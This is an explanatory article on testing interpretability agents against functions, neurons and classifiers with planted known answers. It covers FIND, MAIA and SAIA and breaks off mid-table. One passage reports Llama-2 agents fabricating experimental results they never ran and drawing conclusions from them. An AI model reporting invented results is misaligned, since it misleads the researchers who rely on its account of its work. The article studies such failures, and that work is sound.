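# Testing interpretability agents against planted ground-truth functions and mechanisms

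## What is an interpretability agent, and how can it be tested against a known answer?

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what neural networks compute internally and why they behave as they do. Engineers choose a network's architecture and training procedure, but training sets the millions or billions of numbers (the weights) that determine its behaviour, and nobody writes down what those numbers are for. Early researchers worked this out largely by hand, one component at a time. An interpretability agent is a language model that does part of this work. It chooses and runs experiments on another system, called its target, reads the results, and writes an explanation of what the target does. The target may be anything from a single neuron to a whole model.

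An agent's explanation of an ordinary network can be fluent but wrong, and researchers have no known answer to check it against. They therefore test agents on targets with planted ground truth, meaning a function or mechanism they built into the target, so they know the correct explanation in advance. A testbed is a set of such targets with rules for access and scoring.

### The parts of a network

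Most of these language models are transformers, the architecture behind current chatbots. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers for each one. This list is called the residual stream, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes it as a shared channel. Each layer reads from it and adds its own result, and after the last layer the model converts the total into a probability for every possible next token.

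An activation is any number that the network computes while processing an input. A neuron produces one activation per token. If a neuron's activation were 7.3 on the word "blue" and 0 on the word "the", and it behaved similarly on other text, it would look like a detector for blue. Neurons sit in multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process each token's position separately and often retrieve facts, such as which country Paris is in. Attention heads move information between positions. One common kind copies each token's identity to the next position.

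A circuit is a subset of a model's components that together carry out a task. The textbook example uses two attention heads. Suppose a text contains "Anna Karlsson" and later "Anna" again. At "Karlsson", the first head stores the information that the previous word was "Anna". At the later "Anna", the second head uses this information to locate "Karlsson" and raises its probability as the next word.

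Single neurons are often a poor unit of study because many respond to several unrelated concepts. Researchers address this with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small extra network that learns to approximate a list of activations *h* as a weighted sum of a few entries from a large dictionary *D*. In symbols, *h* ≈ *Dz*, where nearly every number in *z* is zero. Each dictionary entry, called an SAE feature, is a direction in the space of activations. One feature might be active only on Python code that reads and writes files.

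### The experiments

The experiments an agent can run depend on its access to the system it is studying. With black-box access, it can only choose inputs and see outputs. With white-box access, it can also read or change the system's activations or weights.

Querying is the basic black-box experiment, in which the agent sends the target a word, a sentence or a number and records the output. Exemplars, which are inputs supplied in advance to show what the target responds to, save the agent some searching. They are usually the passages from a large body of text on which a neuron's activation was highest, so they give little information about inputs that activate it weakly or not at all.

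The white-box experiments are mostly causal interventions, which change an activation in order to see what happens to the output. Ablation removes a component's contribution by setting its activation to zero or to its average value. Activation patching replaces it with the activation from a run on some other input. Take the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The experimenter runs the model on the first prompt, but overwrites the output of one attention head with what that head produced on the second. If the probability of "Paris" collapses, the head was carrying something that distinguishes the two landmarks. Barez and colleagues write the effect of a set of components *S* on input *x* as

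*s*(*x*) = *M*(normal run on *x*) − *M*(run on *x* with *S* replaced),

where *M* is whatever the experimenter has decided to measure, here the probability of "Paris". A score near zero doesn't prove that the component is idle, since networks often contain redundant pathways and another component may do the same work.

The logit lens reads a model's internal state without changing it. It takes the residual stream at a middle layer and converts it into next-token scores, a step that normally happens only at the end. This estimates what the model would predict if it stopped at that layer. The estimate can mislead because middle layers may store information in a format that doesn't suit the final conversion, and because a token the lens decodes may play no part in the model's computation.

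Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations while the model runs. To get a direction for refusal, for example, the experimenter averages the activations on requests the model refuses and subtracts the average on requests it answers. If adding this difference makes the model refuse harmless requests, the direction has some causal influence on refusal. It may not be the only such direction, and adding it may well also disturb other things.

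### From labels to experiments

Language models were used to explain neurons before they were used to run experiments. The best-known early project, *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), used OpenAI's GPT-4 to label neurons in the much smaller GPT-2 XL. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023), which later reworked the prompts, describes the procedure. Bills and colleagues ran 60,000 text excerpts through GPT-2 XL. For each of its 307,200 neurons, they picked the five excerpts that activated it most strongly and had GPT-4 summarise what those excerpts had in common. To score a label, they had GPT-4 use it to predict the neuron's activations on new text, then measured how well the predictions correlated with the real activations.

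This is one-pass labelling, in which the explanation comes from a fixed set of data, with no further experiments. The method scaled, but the labels were mostly poor. OpenAI's announcement of the same title reports that just over 1,000 neurons, about a third of one percent, got an explanation scoring at least 0.8. Scores rose when GPT-4 proposed counterexamples and revised its label after seeing the neuron's activations on them. The stated aim was for models to form and test hypotheses "just as an interpretability researcher would".

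Later that year, in *FIND*, Schwettmann, Shaham and colleagues (2023) gave language models the means to do that and called the result an automated interpretability agent. MIT CSAIL's *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (2024) describes the same cycle for MAIA, an agent that studies vision models and can generate and edit its own test images. The language model that drives such an agent is called its backbone. A scaffold of prompts, fixed steps, code and tools carries out the backbone's written instructions, such as "run the neuron on these six words", and returns the numbers.

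### One loop, on an invented neuron

Suppose that the target is a neuron in a language model and that, unknown to the agent, it fires on road vehicles. (The case is made up, though it stays close to a transcript that Schwettmann and colleagues printed.)

The agent first looks at exemplars. The neuron's highest activations, between 8 and 9, are on "car", "bus" and "lorry" in ordinary sentences. The obvious hypothesis is that the neuron detects vehicles.

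More cars and buses would be a weak test, because they would score high whether the concept was vehicles, road traffic or heavy machinery. So the agent writes sentences for which these hypotheses predict different scores. "Van" gives 8.7 and "motorcycle" 8.1, but "ferry" and "helicopter" give about 0.1, and "train" only 1.2. "Vehicles" was therefore too broad, so the agent narrows the hypothesis to road vehicles and tests that too. "Traffic light" and "pedestrian" score near zero, so the neuron isn't responding to everything found on a street. "Coach" scores 7.9 in "the coach pulled into the station" but 0.3 in "the coach shouted at the striker", so the neuron isn't matching spelling either. "Bicycle" scores 4, an intermediate value that the final explanation ought to mention.

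With white-box access, the agent can also test how the neuron affects the model's output. It ablates the neuron and gives the model the words "She parked the". The probability of "car" drops from 0.61 to 0.44, while the probability of "boat" after "She moored the" hardly changes. The agent then reports that the neuron fires on words for motor vehicles that use roads, about half as strongly on bicycles, and barely on trains. It adds that in the one sentence about parking it tried, ablating the neuron made the model less likely to predict "car".

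This example shows most of the ways an agent can fail. An agent that stopped after the exemplars would have reported "vehicles". One that tested only vans and taxis would have fallen into confirmation bias, because every result would have supported whatever hypothesis it held at the time. An agent that wrote "this neuron is how the model understands traffic" would be overclaiming, because one ablation, tested on two sentences, can't support that.

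### Why real networks have no answer key

The invented example stated the right answer in its first sentence, but in a real network nobody decided that a neuron should track road vehicles. Training adjusted its weights to reduce the model's errors, and the result may have no short description. OpenAI points to neurons that mix many concepts, and to concepts for which people may have no words. Circuits also leave some behaviour unexplained. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variation in behaviour.

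Without a known answer, researchers can compare a machine's explanation with a person's, but the person is guessing too. Lee and colleagues compared their explanations with earlier ones by GPT-4, which they noted were not ground truth. Checking predictions on new text, as Bills and colleagues did, is a sounder test, but an explanation can score well and still have large errors. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested whether the neurons with the highest-scoring GPT-4 labels fired on all text that referred to the named concept and on no other text. Precision was 0.64 and recall was 0.50, where a perfect label would score 1 on both. The study also found no evidence that the neurons played the causal role the labels implied.

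### Four ways to plant an answer

The most direct solution is for a researcher to write a function, such as "return the country's capital, unless the country is in South America", and let the agent query it without seeing the code. The researcher controls every detail, including any noise or exceptions, but the function has no learned parts and usually no internals to examine in a white-box experiment.

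Researchers can also simulate a neuron by using an existing model to generate its responses. For example, a language model can score how closely a word relates to "road transport", or an image model can score how much of a picture shows a dog. The researcher still chooses the concept, but the responses are somewhat untidy, like those of a real neuron, with intermediate scores for words like "bicycle". One limitation is that the concept is always one that a person had a phrase for, while a real neuron may respond to something harder to name. Another is that the answer key is only as accurate as the scoring model.

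For white-box work, researchers can write a short program, such as one that sorts a list, and compile it into the weights of a transformer's attention heads and MLP layers. They then know which component does which step, so they can grade an agent's account of the circuit as well as the behaviour. These transformers are small, do simple tasks, and tend to be much tidier inside than ones produced by ordinary training.

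Last, researchers can fine-tune a rule or behaviour into a language model, which means training an existing model a little further until, for example, it recommends one brand of car whenever a user mentions travel. The agent then has to investigate a real model that also has much other behaviour. Researchers have less control over this kind of test, because they know what they trained the model to do but not which weights now implement it, and the extra training may have changed other behaviour without anyone noticing.

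The four targets differ in how much of their behaviour the known answer covers. It covers everything a written function does, but only one of a fine-tuned model's thousands of behaviours, so an agent that reports something else about the model may have found a real quirk that nobody planted. A separate and harder question is whether any of these targets is realistic enough to predict how an agent will perform on an ordinary network.

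### The first small tests

Researchers were using planted answers before interpretability agents existed. In 2023, Bills and colleagues created 19 "neuron puzzles", which were artificial patterns of activation over text, each made by hand to fit a chosen role. They used one person's attempts as a human baseline. The set was too small to support strong conclusions. When Lee and colleagues used the puzzles to compare five prompts on two models, they scored each explanation by its similarity to the true one, on a scale where 1 means identical in direction. All ten averages fell between 0.84 and 0.87, and the differences were of borderline statistical significance.

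Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining black box text modules in natural language with language models*, went further, with 54 synthetic modules, each built around a known topic such as "related to math". A module uses an embedding model, which turns text into a point in space so that similar texts lie close together. The module returns

*f*(*x*) = −‖*e*(*x*) − *e*(*k*)‖,

the negative distance between the input *x* and the topic phrase *k*, so that text nearer the topic gets a higher value. Their method, SASC, ran a module on three-word phrases from a body of text and gave GPT-3 a sample of the phrases that scored highest, from which GPT-3 drafted five candidate explanations. GPT-3 then wrote ten sentences that fitted each candidate and ten that didn't, and SASC kept the candidate for which the module's responses to the two groups differed most.

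SASC recovered the topic for 88% of the modules. This fell to 67% when the phrases came from a randomly chosen dataset, which might contain little on the topic, and to 68% when the researchers added heavy noise to the responses. Without the final round of testing, the same method recovered the topic for 75%, 54% and 46% of the modules in these three settings. So even one round of testing helped, most of all when the responses were noisy. SASC wasn't an agent, though, because it chose among its first guesses and never revised them.

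In one error, it answered "language" for a module about ungrammatical text, a description that fits every input. Singh and colleagues suspected that some failures occurred because the modules themselves captured their topics imperfectly, which is why a planted answer also needs checking.

Such checks have since become common, and *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) lists several projects that judge explanations on units with known concepts. But the earlier benchmarks had only 19 puzzles and 54 topics, and every topic was a single phrase with no exceptions to find. Schwettmann and colleagues called these benchmarks "tiny" and built FIND, which has more than 2,000 functions. Many of them include noise, combined rules or a region where the rule does not hold.

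## How well do agents describe synthetic functions they can only query?

FIND contains 2,275 functions: 1,000 that take numbers, 1,000 that take strings of text, and 275 that imitate parts of a neural network. The agent can only choose inputs and see the outputs, and it must describe each function in words. For the number and string functions, it also writes Python code that should behave like the hidden function. Schwettmann and colleagues based the harder functions on behaviors researchers had already seen in trained networks, such as neurons that respond to two unrelated concepts.

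### How the functions work

Each numeric function starts as a standard formula, such as *ax* + *b*, |*x*| or a sine wave, with randomly drawn parameters. The researchers made many of these functions harder in one of four ways, each applied to roughly 15% of the set. Composition adds or multiplies two formulas, as in (*ax* + *b*) + |*x*|. Noise adds a random amount to the output, so the agent has to estimate the underlying formula. Corruption overwrites part of the function's range with values close to its overall average. Approximation replaces the formula with a small neural network trained to imitate it on inputs between −100 and 100. The agent can query any input from −128 to 128, including those outside the network's training range.

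Corruption is easy to miss. A bounded corrupted interval is only 5 to 20 units long, and if ten inputs are picked at random from the whole range, the chance that at least one lands in a 10-unit interval is about one in three.

Among the string functions, 30% apply one operation, such as reversing a word or moving its last letter one step along the alphabet, so that "abc" becomes "abd". The other 70% chain two operations. An agent might enter "apple", get back "elppb", and have to work out that the function reverses the word and replaces "a" with "b".

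For the simulated neural modules, the researchers used Vicuna-13B, an open chatbot model built on Meta's LLaMA. Take the module for "plants and botany". Each time the agent submits a word, the module passes it to Vicuna with an instruction to answer 1 if the word relates to plants and botany and 0 if it doesn't. The module then returns

*s* = *p*₁ / (*p*₀ + *p*₁),

where *p*₁ and *p*₀ are the probabilities that Vicuna assigns to the answers 1 and 0. This gives a graded score between 0 and 1. There are 140 such modules for single concepts and 60 more in which Vicuna must answer 1 for either of two concepts, such as winter sports or plants.

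The remaining 75 modules each apply a factual relation, such as the capital of a country, the colour of a gemstone or the composer of an opera. Each of the 25 relations has one clean version and two versions with an exception. For example, one capital-city module returns "undefined" for every country in Asia.

Vicuna simulated most of these functions well. It gave words that people had associated with a concept an average score of 0.85, against 0.08 for words from other concepts, and its answers on the relations were 91.2% accurate. A few modules were poor, though. The hiking module averaged only 0.38 on words associated with hiking. The module for "the relationship of an element to its class" averaged 0.89 on associated words and 0.71 on unrelated ones, so its scores gave an agent very little evidence for identifying the concept.

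### Two recorded investigations

Schwettmann and colleagues printed two of GPT-4's investigations in full. In one, the hidden function was

*f*(*x*) = −4.5 tanh((2π/5.9)(*x* − 5.7)) + 5.2.

Because the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is an S-shaped curve, this function stays at about 9.7 for low inputs, drops steeply around *x* = 5.7 and stays at about 0.7 for higher inputs.

GPT-4 first queried the function at −129, −128, 0, 128 and 129. The function returned about 9.7 for the first three inputs and 0.7 for the last two. After trying six more values, GPT-4 placed the change somewhere between −50 and 50 and queried every whole number in that range. This sensible search found the change, with outputs that included 8.05 at 5, 3.81 at 6, 1.23 at 7 and 0.76 at 8.

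GPT-4 then reported that the function falls between −6 and 0. It also mentioned "some noise", although the function has none. Its first batch of queries contradicted the report, since the function had returned 9.7 at 0, where GPT-4's code returns 0.7. The agent had run the right experiment but misread the result. FIND might not have counted this as a failure. The code is badly wrong on only about 12 of the 256 units in the scored range, so its mean squared error over that range is about 4% of the function's mean square, which is within the 10% pass mark.

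The other investigation concerned a module for "road transport"; the invented vehicle neuron described earlier was based on it. GPT-4 tried six everyday words, and only "car" scored high, at 0.98. In a batch that mixed emotions with vehicles, "bicycle" scored 0.41 and "airplane" almost zero. GPT-4 guessed that the module responded to transport and then tested other kinds. "Bus" scored 0.98, "train" 0.13 and "boat" close to zero. In the last batch, "motorcycle" scored 0.95 and "scooter" 0.54, while "helicopter", "submarine" and "spaceship" scored close to zero.

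GPT-4 concluded that the module was selective for "ground transportation vehicles". This is nearly right, but it wrongly includes trains, even though the agent had seen the low score for "train". The agent also never tried words like "motorway" or "traffic", which would have shown whether the module was selective for vehicles only or for anything related to roads.

### Scores and typical misses

The table gives each agent's success rate as a percentage. For the module columns and those marked "description", a judge model read the agent's description and picked which of three examples matched it, so random guessing would score about 33%.

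| Backbone | Numbers (code) | Strings (code) | Strings (description) | Concept modules | Relation modules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 0 | 0 | 33 | 34 | 46 |
| Llama-2-70B | 1 | 1 | 33 | 34 | 47 |
| GPT-3.5 | 12 | 13 | 66 | 39 | 37 |
| GPT-4 | 33 | 23 | 82 | 56 | 78 |

Schwettmann and colleagues' main finding was that even the best agent failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. The agents used models from 2023, and their errors are now more interesting than their scores.

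The agent missed exceptions more consistently than anything else. When a relation module had one, the agent almost always overlooked it and described the module much as it described the clean version. The prompt had mentioned that the rule might not hold for some inputs and asked for a description of any such region. The researchers think the agent probably tried too few inputs. It also missed small corrupted stretches of numeric functions in the same way.

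Compositions were usually harder to describe than single operations. When a module responds to both winter sports and plants, an agent that has found only winter sports can explain every high score so far and has no evidence of the second concept. Very specific concepts were also hard, because agents tended to start with words like "apple" and "dog", which reveal nothing about a module that responds to arachnids.

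The Llama-2 agents failed much earlier in the process, often inventing the function's outputs without ever running it. In one transcript, where the module was for journalism, Llama-2-13B asked the user for some words to test and in the same message gave made-up results of 0.8 for "dog", 0.4 for "tree", 0.6 for "car" and 0.3 for "house". It concluded that the function responded to physical objects. The researchers tried several prompts to stop this, and the best one told the model to analyse only outputs that the function had produced. Both Llama-2 agents still scored at or near chance on strings and concepts. The fabricated report looked much like a real one, so a reader would have needed the log of function calls to tell them apart.

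### Stronger models and hidden programs

Later tests use different targets, so their scores aren't comparable with FIND's, but some compare several generations of model on the same task. *CodeARC* (Wei, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on 1,114 hidden Python functions taken from collections of programming exercises. The agent starts with ten input-output pairs and may see 30 in total. It may also submit a program to a checker twice. If the checker finds an input on which the program and the hidden function disagree, it returns that input as a counterexample.

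With function names hidden, success rates for 18 models ranged from 4.8% for Llama-3.2-3B to 52.7% for OpenAI's o3-mini. GPT-4o, a later model than the GPT-4 in FIND, solved 28.7%. The top three were all reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. They also used less data, with o3-mini averaging 16 pairs and GPT-4o averaging 25. Revealing the function's name, such as "is_palindrome", raised o3-mini's success rate to 59.5%, so part of what looks like induction can be recognition. The checker also helps a lot, and nothing like it exists for a neuron in an ordinary network.

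Results were similar on a wider range of targets. In *Investigating Advanced Reasoning of Large Language Models via Black-Box Environment Interaction*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025) built 96 black boxes that included ciphers, logic circuits, mechanical systems and opponents in simple games. A model got 10 or 20 turns to explore a box and then had to show that it understood it, usually by predicting outputs for new inputs. The best of 19 models, OpenAI's o3, averaged over 70% on most of the easy boxes and about 40% on most of the hard ones. Yin and colleagues attributed the failures to poor planning, since the models didn't adapt their exploration to what they had already learned.

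In *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?*, Geng, Arumugam and colleagues (2025) tested how much it helps a model to choose its own inputs. They gave GPT-4o three kinds of black box: programs that transform lists, formal languages (rules for which strings of symbols are allowed) and an equation from economics. In one condition the model saw only random examples, and in another it saw ten and then made its own queries.

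Given only random examples, GPT-4o stopped improving after about ten, even when it got a hundred. A Bayesian learner that the researchers used for comparison kept improving. This program holds many candidate rules and updates its confidence in each as data arrives. It had the advantage that its candidates were sure to include the right kind of rule, but GPT-4o's plateau still suggests that GPT-4o was wasting evidence.

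Letting GPT-4o make its own queries raised its scores on all three kinds of box. In one case, strings in the hidden language had some number of As, then the same number of Bs, then twice as many Cs. GPT-4o first guessed that the numbers of As and Bs could vary independently. The box rejected "ABCCCC" and accepted "AABBCCCC", and after several such tests GPT-4o found the correct rule.

Geng and colleagues then gave all the queries and answers from one GPT-4o run to a second run, which could only read them. The second run did worse than the first. A Llama model also did worse with GPT-4o's data than with its own queries. The second GPT-4o run did not see the analysis that accompanied the first run's queries, so the benefit may come from reasoning between experiments as much as from choosing them. When GPT-4o analysed its data before each group of queries, its score rose from 43.4 to 50.8 out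 of 100 on programs and from 24.1 to 34.7 on formal languages.

The researchers also read 20 bad failures of each kind from the condition without queries. In 17 of the program failures, the model proposed an overcomplicated hypothesis based on structure that wasn't in the data. In 16 of the equation failures, it overlooked information it already had, similar to what GPT-4 did with the tanh function two years earlier.

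### Choosing the next input

If poor choice of inputs is the trouble, ordinary code can take over that job. Chan and Cotterell (2026), in *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*, did this on the CodeARC functions. Their method has a language model write many candidate programs that fit the data so far, runs them all on a pool of possible inputs, and groups together the programs that behave identically. It then picks the input *x* with the highest expected information gain,

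gain(*x*) = *H*(now) − Σ *p*(*y* | *x*) · *H*(after seeing *y*),

where the sum runs over the possible outputs *y* and *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. Suppose four behaviours are equally likely, which makes *H* 2 bits. An input on which all four give the same output gains nothing. One that splits them two against two gains 1 bit, and one on which all four differ settles the matter. After each answer, the method discards the programs that got it wrong, and it stops when one behaviour holds more than half of the remaining weight.

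The new method raised accuracy for five of the six small models and lowered it for Ministral-8B. Olmo3-7B gained the most, rising from 11.3% to 33.2%, even though the ordinary agent could consult the checker twice and the new method never did. Simpler ways of choosing inputs, including random choice, reached similar accuracy within the same procedure but took more rounds.

The main obstacle was overconfidence. When most of a model's first candidates agreed on a behaviour, that behaviour was correct far less often than the level of agreement implied. If nearly all the candidates share a mistake, no input looks worth testing, and the method stops early on the wrong program. Better experiments can't lead the method to a program that the model never proposed.

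### Good predictions from the wrong rule

Hidden laws of physics can be used to test whether a model understands a function or only predicts it. *NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025) alters familiar laws, for example by changing an exponent, so that a model can't recite the textbook version. It has 324 tasks in 12 areas of physics. GPT-5 did best, finding the correct formula on 75.9% of tasks overall and 40.3% on complex systems, according to a third-party summary (PaperNotes, *NewtonBench*).

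*Explore, Then Commit* (Mandve and Fernando, 2026) tested two older models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, on a simpler part of the benchmark. It compared agents that chose their own measurements with agents that had a planning program choose for them. On medium-difficulty tasks, where both could run Python, planning cut GPT-4.1's measurements from 43.0 to 8.9 per task and its average error from 0.626 to 0.149. The share of laws it recovered rose much less, from 37.5% to 43.1%. The planned agents also got automatic numerical analysis that the others lacked, so planning may not explain all of the improvement. Two-thirds of the planned GPT-4.1 runs ended with an error of 0.1 or less, so a good number of them predicted the outputs closely with a wrong formula.

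In *Playing ZendoWorld* (2026), agents propose new scenes to work out a logical rule about what they see. Agents built on vision-language models proposed experiments that gave them almost no information. Here too, an agent could be highly accurate on the examples without having found the rule. *DiscoverPhysics* (2026) suits this problem well because it grades an agent's predictions and its explanation separately.

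Some hidden-rule tests have become much easier for the newest agents. *DiG-bench* (2026) has 70 small games that hide both their rules and their goal. *Schema* (2026) describes an agent that writes its theory of a game as a runnable program, checks the program against everything it has seen and uses it to plan the next experiment. The agent solved all 21 of the public games.

Larger targets are still difficult. In *GameReplica* (2026), agents play a web game and then rebuild it. The best agent scored 71.6%, and the others scored between 4.0% and 43.0%. In *ChiProgramBench* (2026), agents try to rebuild 18 hidden electronic circuits by experimenting on their pins. Only 12.0% of the black-box attempts passed every test, and telling agents the circuit's purpose and the role of each pin raised that to 14.8%. Sixteen submissions scored above 99% but still got at least one case wrong, much as a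 FIND agent could describe the capital-city module well but leave out Asia.

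## How well do agents describe artificial vision neurons with known selectivity?

An agent can query a FIND function with any word or number, but to test a neuron in a vision model it needs images, often specific ones, such as the same dog with and without a leash. MAIA, the vision agent introduced earlier, gets these images by writing short Python programs that call other models.

### How MAIA works

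MAIA is built on GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images. MIT CSAIL gave GPT-4V a list of functions and a prompt explaining the task. The scaffold runs MAIA's programs. For each image a program submits, the scaffold returns the neuron's activation and a copy of the image darkened everywhere except the region that activated the neuron.

One tool retrieves 15 exemplars from a large collection of images, another generates a picture from a phrase, and a third edits a picture according to an instruction such as "replace the bowtie with a plain shirt". A description tool shows images to a fresh copy of GPT-4V that has not been given the current hypotheses. MIT CSAIL added this tool to limit confirmation bias, though MAIA still sometimes settled on a label after one high-scoring picture. When MAIA accepts a hypothesis, it writes a description of the neuron and a short label.

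Errors in MAIA's image tools sometimes led it to the wrong answer. The editor struggled with unusual requests, such as replacing a person with a vase, and the generator sometimes gave an attribute to the wrong object. A better image generator improved MAIA's results. MAIA may also finish without an answer. When *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) used it to label real neurons in two networks, about 10 neurons in one and 20 in the other had no description after the first run.

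### Building a neuron out of a detector

MIT CSAIL made its synthetic neurons from two existing models. Grounding DINO takes an image and a phrase, draws a box around anything that matches the phrase, and gives each match a confidence score. SAM then outlines the object in each box. In a synthetic "dog" neuron, the outline serves as the highlighted region and the confidence score as the activation. Matches that score below a fixed threshold don't activate the neuron. MAIA studies it with the same functions it uses on a real neuron.

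The planted concepts come from 60,000 human-written descriptions of real neurons in seven vision models. MIT CSAIL reports 85 artificial neurons, although its printed list has 88. In that list, 45 neurons respond to a single concept, such as stripes. Another 24 respond to either of two concepts, such as trucks or trains, and 19 respond to one concept only when another is present, such as a dog when there is also a leash.

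The scoring rules make the compound neurons harder to describe than they might sound. If a picture contains both a truck and a train, the neuron returns the average of their scores. A truck at 0.8 and a train at 0.6 give 0.7, which is lower than the truck's score alone, so an agent looking for higher activations has no reason to put the two together. The dog-and-leash neuron returns only the dog's outline and score. The leash stays in the darkened part of the picture, so nothing in the output shows that it matters.

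### Telling "dog" from "dog, if a leash is present"

Suppose an agent is studying the dog-and-leash neuron, and all 15 exemplars show a highlighted dog. The label "dog" fits them all. An observant agent would see that every dog is on a leash, but most of the pictures probably also show a person and a pavement, because dogs on leashes are usually out for a walk.

As with the vehicle neuron, more of the same would tell the agent nothing. It needs pictures that separate the dog from the leash:

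| Picture | "Dog" | "Dog, if a leash is present" | "Dog or leash" | "Leash" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog on a leash | high | high | high | high |
| Dog without a leash | high | low | high | low |
| Leash without a dog | low | low | high | high |

Only the correct hypothesis predicts high, low and low. The agent still has to rule out the person and the pavement, and editing is better for this than generating new pictures because it leaves the rest of the scene unchanged. In an invented example, a dog on a walk scores 0.72, and the score falls to zero when the agent replaces the leash with a ribbon. A dog on a leash in an empty kitchen scores 0.68. The agent can now report the condition with some confidence, but it should check the edited picture first. If the editor left the leash in place, the score would stay high and the agent would wrongly conclude that the leash was irrelevant.

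MAIA's prompt was badly suited to this kind of neuron because it instructed MAIA to update its hypotheses only when an image scored higher than in earlier experiments. For these neurons, the decisive result is a low score.

### The forced-choice study

Because MIT CSAIL knew each neuron's true label, it could ask people which of two descriptions was closer to it. For each comparison, ten judges recruited online saw a label such as "tail" and had to choose between two descriptions, such as "fluffy and textured animal tails" and "circular objects and animals".

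The descriptions came from MAIA, MILAN and eight interpretability researchers. MILAN is an older one-pass labeller that captions a neuron's exemplars. The researchers used the same tools and instructions as MAIA and wrote their own programs. They described only a quarter of the synthetic neurons, with one person per neuron.

| Comparison | Share of choices for the first |
|---|---|
| MAIA against MILAN | 0.73 |
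| MAIA against human experts | 0.53 |
| Human experts against MILAN | 0.83 |

MAIA clearly outperforms MILAN. The result is a little more impressive because MILAN was trained on the same collection of human descriptions that supplied the planted concepts.

The comparison with experts is much closer to a tie. It covers a quarter of the 85 neurons, or about 21, and ten judges per neuron gives roughly 210 choices. Even if the choices were independent, the margin of error on 0.53 would be about 7 percentage points. MIT CSAIL reported a margin of 0.001, which can't be right for so few neurons. The experts also beat MILAN by more than MAIA did, although MAIA's figure covers all the neurons and the experts' covers only the sample.

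A forced choice only ranks descriptions, so both may be wrong. For the dog-and-leash neuron, "dog" would beat "outdoor scenes" even though it misses the condition. The study also reports a single score per comparison for all three types of neuron, so it doesn't show how often MAIA found a condition or a second concept, the two things agents missed most in FIND.

### What a detector can't plant

The artificial neurons can respond only to concepts that their detector, built from Grounding DINO and SAM, can find. MIT CSAIL checked by hand that the detector could consistently pick out every concept used, which limited the concepts to fairly simple ones. Real vision neurons also respond to edges, or to the wheel-and-spoke pattern that flower petals share with bicycle tyres, and the detector can't reproduce either kind of response.

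As with FIND's simulated modules, the answer key is only as accurate as the model that implements the neuron. If Grounding DINO overlooks a thin leash against a dark coat, the dog-and-leash neuron fails to activate on an image where it should. An agent that noticed this and reported "dogs on clearly visible leashes" would describe the neuron more accurately than the answer key, but a judge might well give it a lower score.

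### Classifiers that rely on the wrong thing

A conditional neuron resembles a common fault in image classifiers, which often recognise an object partly by its surroundings. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas et al., 2025) introduces a testbed of 130 object recognisers with faults of this kind. One recognises birds best on beaches, and another recognises ties best on men. The agent is given the object that each recogniser is supposed to recognise and has to find the attribute that the recogniser relies on.

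Li and colleagues didn't train these faults into networks. Like MAIA's neurons, each target combines existing models under a written rule. Grounding DINO looks for the object, and a second model checks for the attribute. This second model is SigLIP, which matches images to text, or FairFace when the attribute is a person's age or gender. For the bird recogniser, Li and colleagues give the rule as

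score = a random number from 0 to 0.1, if there is no bird;
score = *O*(*x*), if there is a bird on a beach;
score = (1 − *α*) × *O*(*x*), if there is a bird somewhere else,

where *O*(*x*) is Grounding DINO's score for image *x*, and *α* sets the strength of the reliance. Take a bird that Grounding DINO scores at 0.8. With *α* at 0.9, the same bird away from a beach scores 0.08, which is no better than a picture with no bird. With *α* at 0.5 it scores 0.4, and the agent has to notice a difference of degree.

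The planted attributes include colour, material, setting and the object's state, such as whether an umbrella is open. Some of the age and gender faults follow stereotypes, and others deliberately reverse them, as in an apron recogniser that responds more strongly to aprons worn by men. An agent that guesses from general knowledge will do badly on the reversed ones.

### An agent that tests its own conclusion

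The agent, called SAIA, has much the same tools as MAIA and runs on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its main addition is a test of its own conclusions. After SAIA reaches a conclusion, a separate language model reads it and writes twenty prompts for pictures of the object, ten with the suspected attribute, which should score high, and ten without it, which should score low. An image generator makes the pictures and the target scores them. If the average scores of the two groups are too close, SAIA looks at what the high-scoring pictures have in common and starts another round of experiments. It can run up to ten rounds, but usually stops after two to four. Ten rounds cost about $3.

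In one example, the target was a suit recogniser that relied on the wearer being male. SAIA first concluded that it relied on corporate settings. The test contradicted this, because some office pictures scored low and some taken elsewhere scored high. SAIA then compared men and women in suits and changed its answer. In the next test, three of the pictures it expected to score high got 0.75, 0.65 and 0.72, and three it expected to score low got 0.27, 0.19 and 0.17.

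Li and colleagues measured how often a description correctly predicted whether a new picture would score high or low. The accuracy of SAIA's descriptions rose over the rounds towards that of the true description. Its final accuracy was well above that of a MILAN-style labeller and that of a MAIA-style agent with the same tools and backbone. SAIA also beat the best of ten separate runs of the MAIA-style agent, so its advantage doesn't come merely from more attempts.

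This measure is very close to the test that SAIA uses on itself, so some improvement was to be expected. SAIA's advantage was more modest when descriptions were compared with the planted answer. GPT-4, as the judge, was given the true description along with one from SAIA and one from a competitor. When reliance was strong, it chose SAIA's 59% to 62% of the time, depending on the competitor, where 50% would mean no difference. The margin was smaller when reliance was weaker.

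SAIA did worse on the reversed stereotypes, although further rounds still helped. Li and colleagues attribute this to the backbone's assumptions, but the image generator has its own. It almost always drew a man when asked for "a person wearing a tie". This hides the fault in a recogniser that scores ties higher on men, because the agent rarely sees the low score a woman would get. When the researchers varied the share of men in the pictures, SAIA always found the fault, but it needed more rounds when most of the pictures showed men.

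### Two attributes at once

Li and colleagues also built ten recognisers that each rely on two attributes. Five require both, such as a bench that is wooden and on a beach, and five require only one of the two. The table shows how many targets of each kind the agents solved.

| Agent | Needs both: found both | Needs both: found one | Needs either: found both | Needs either: found one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
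| MAIA-style agent | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
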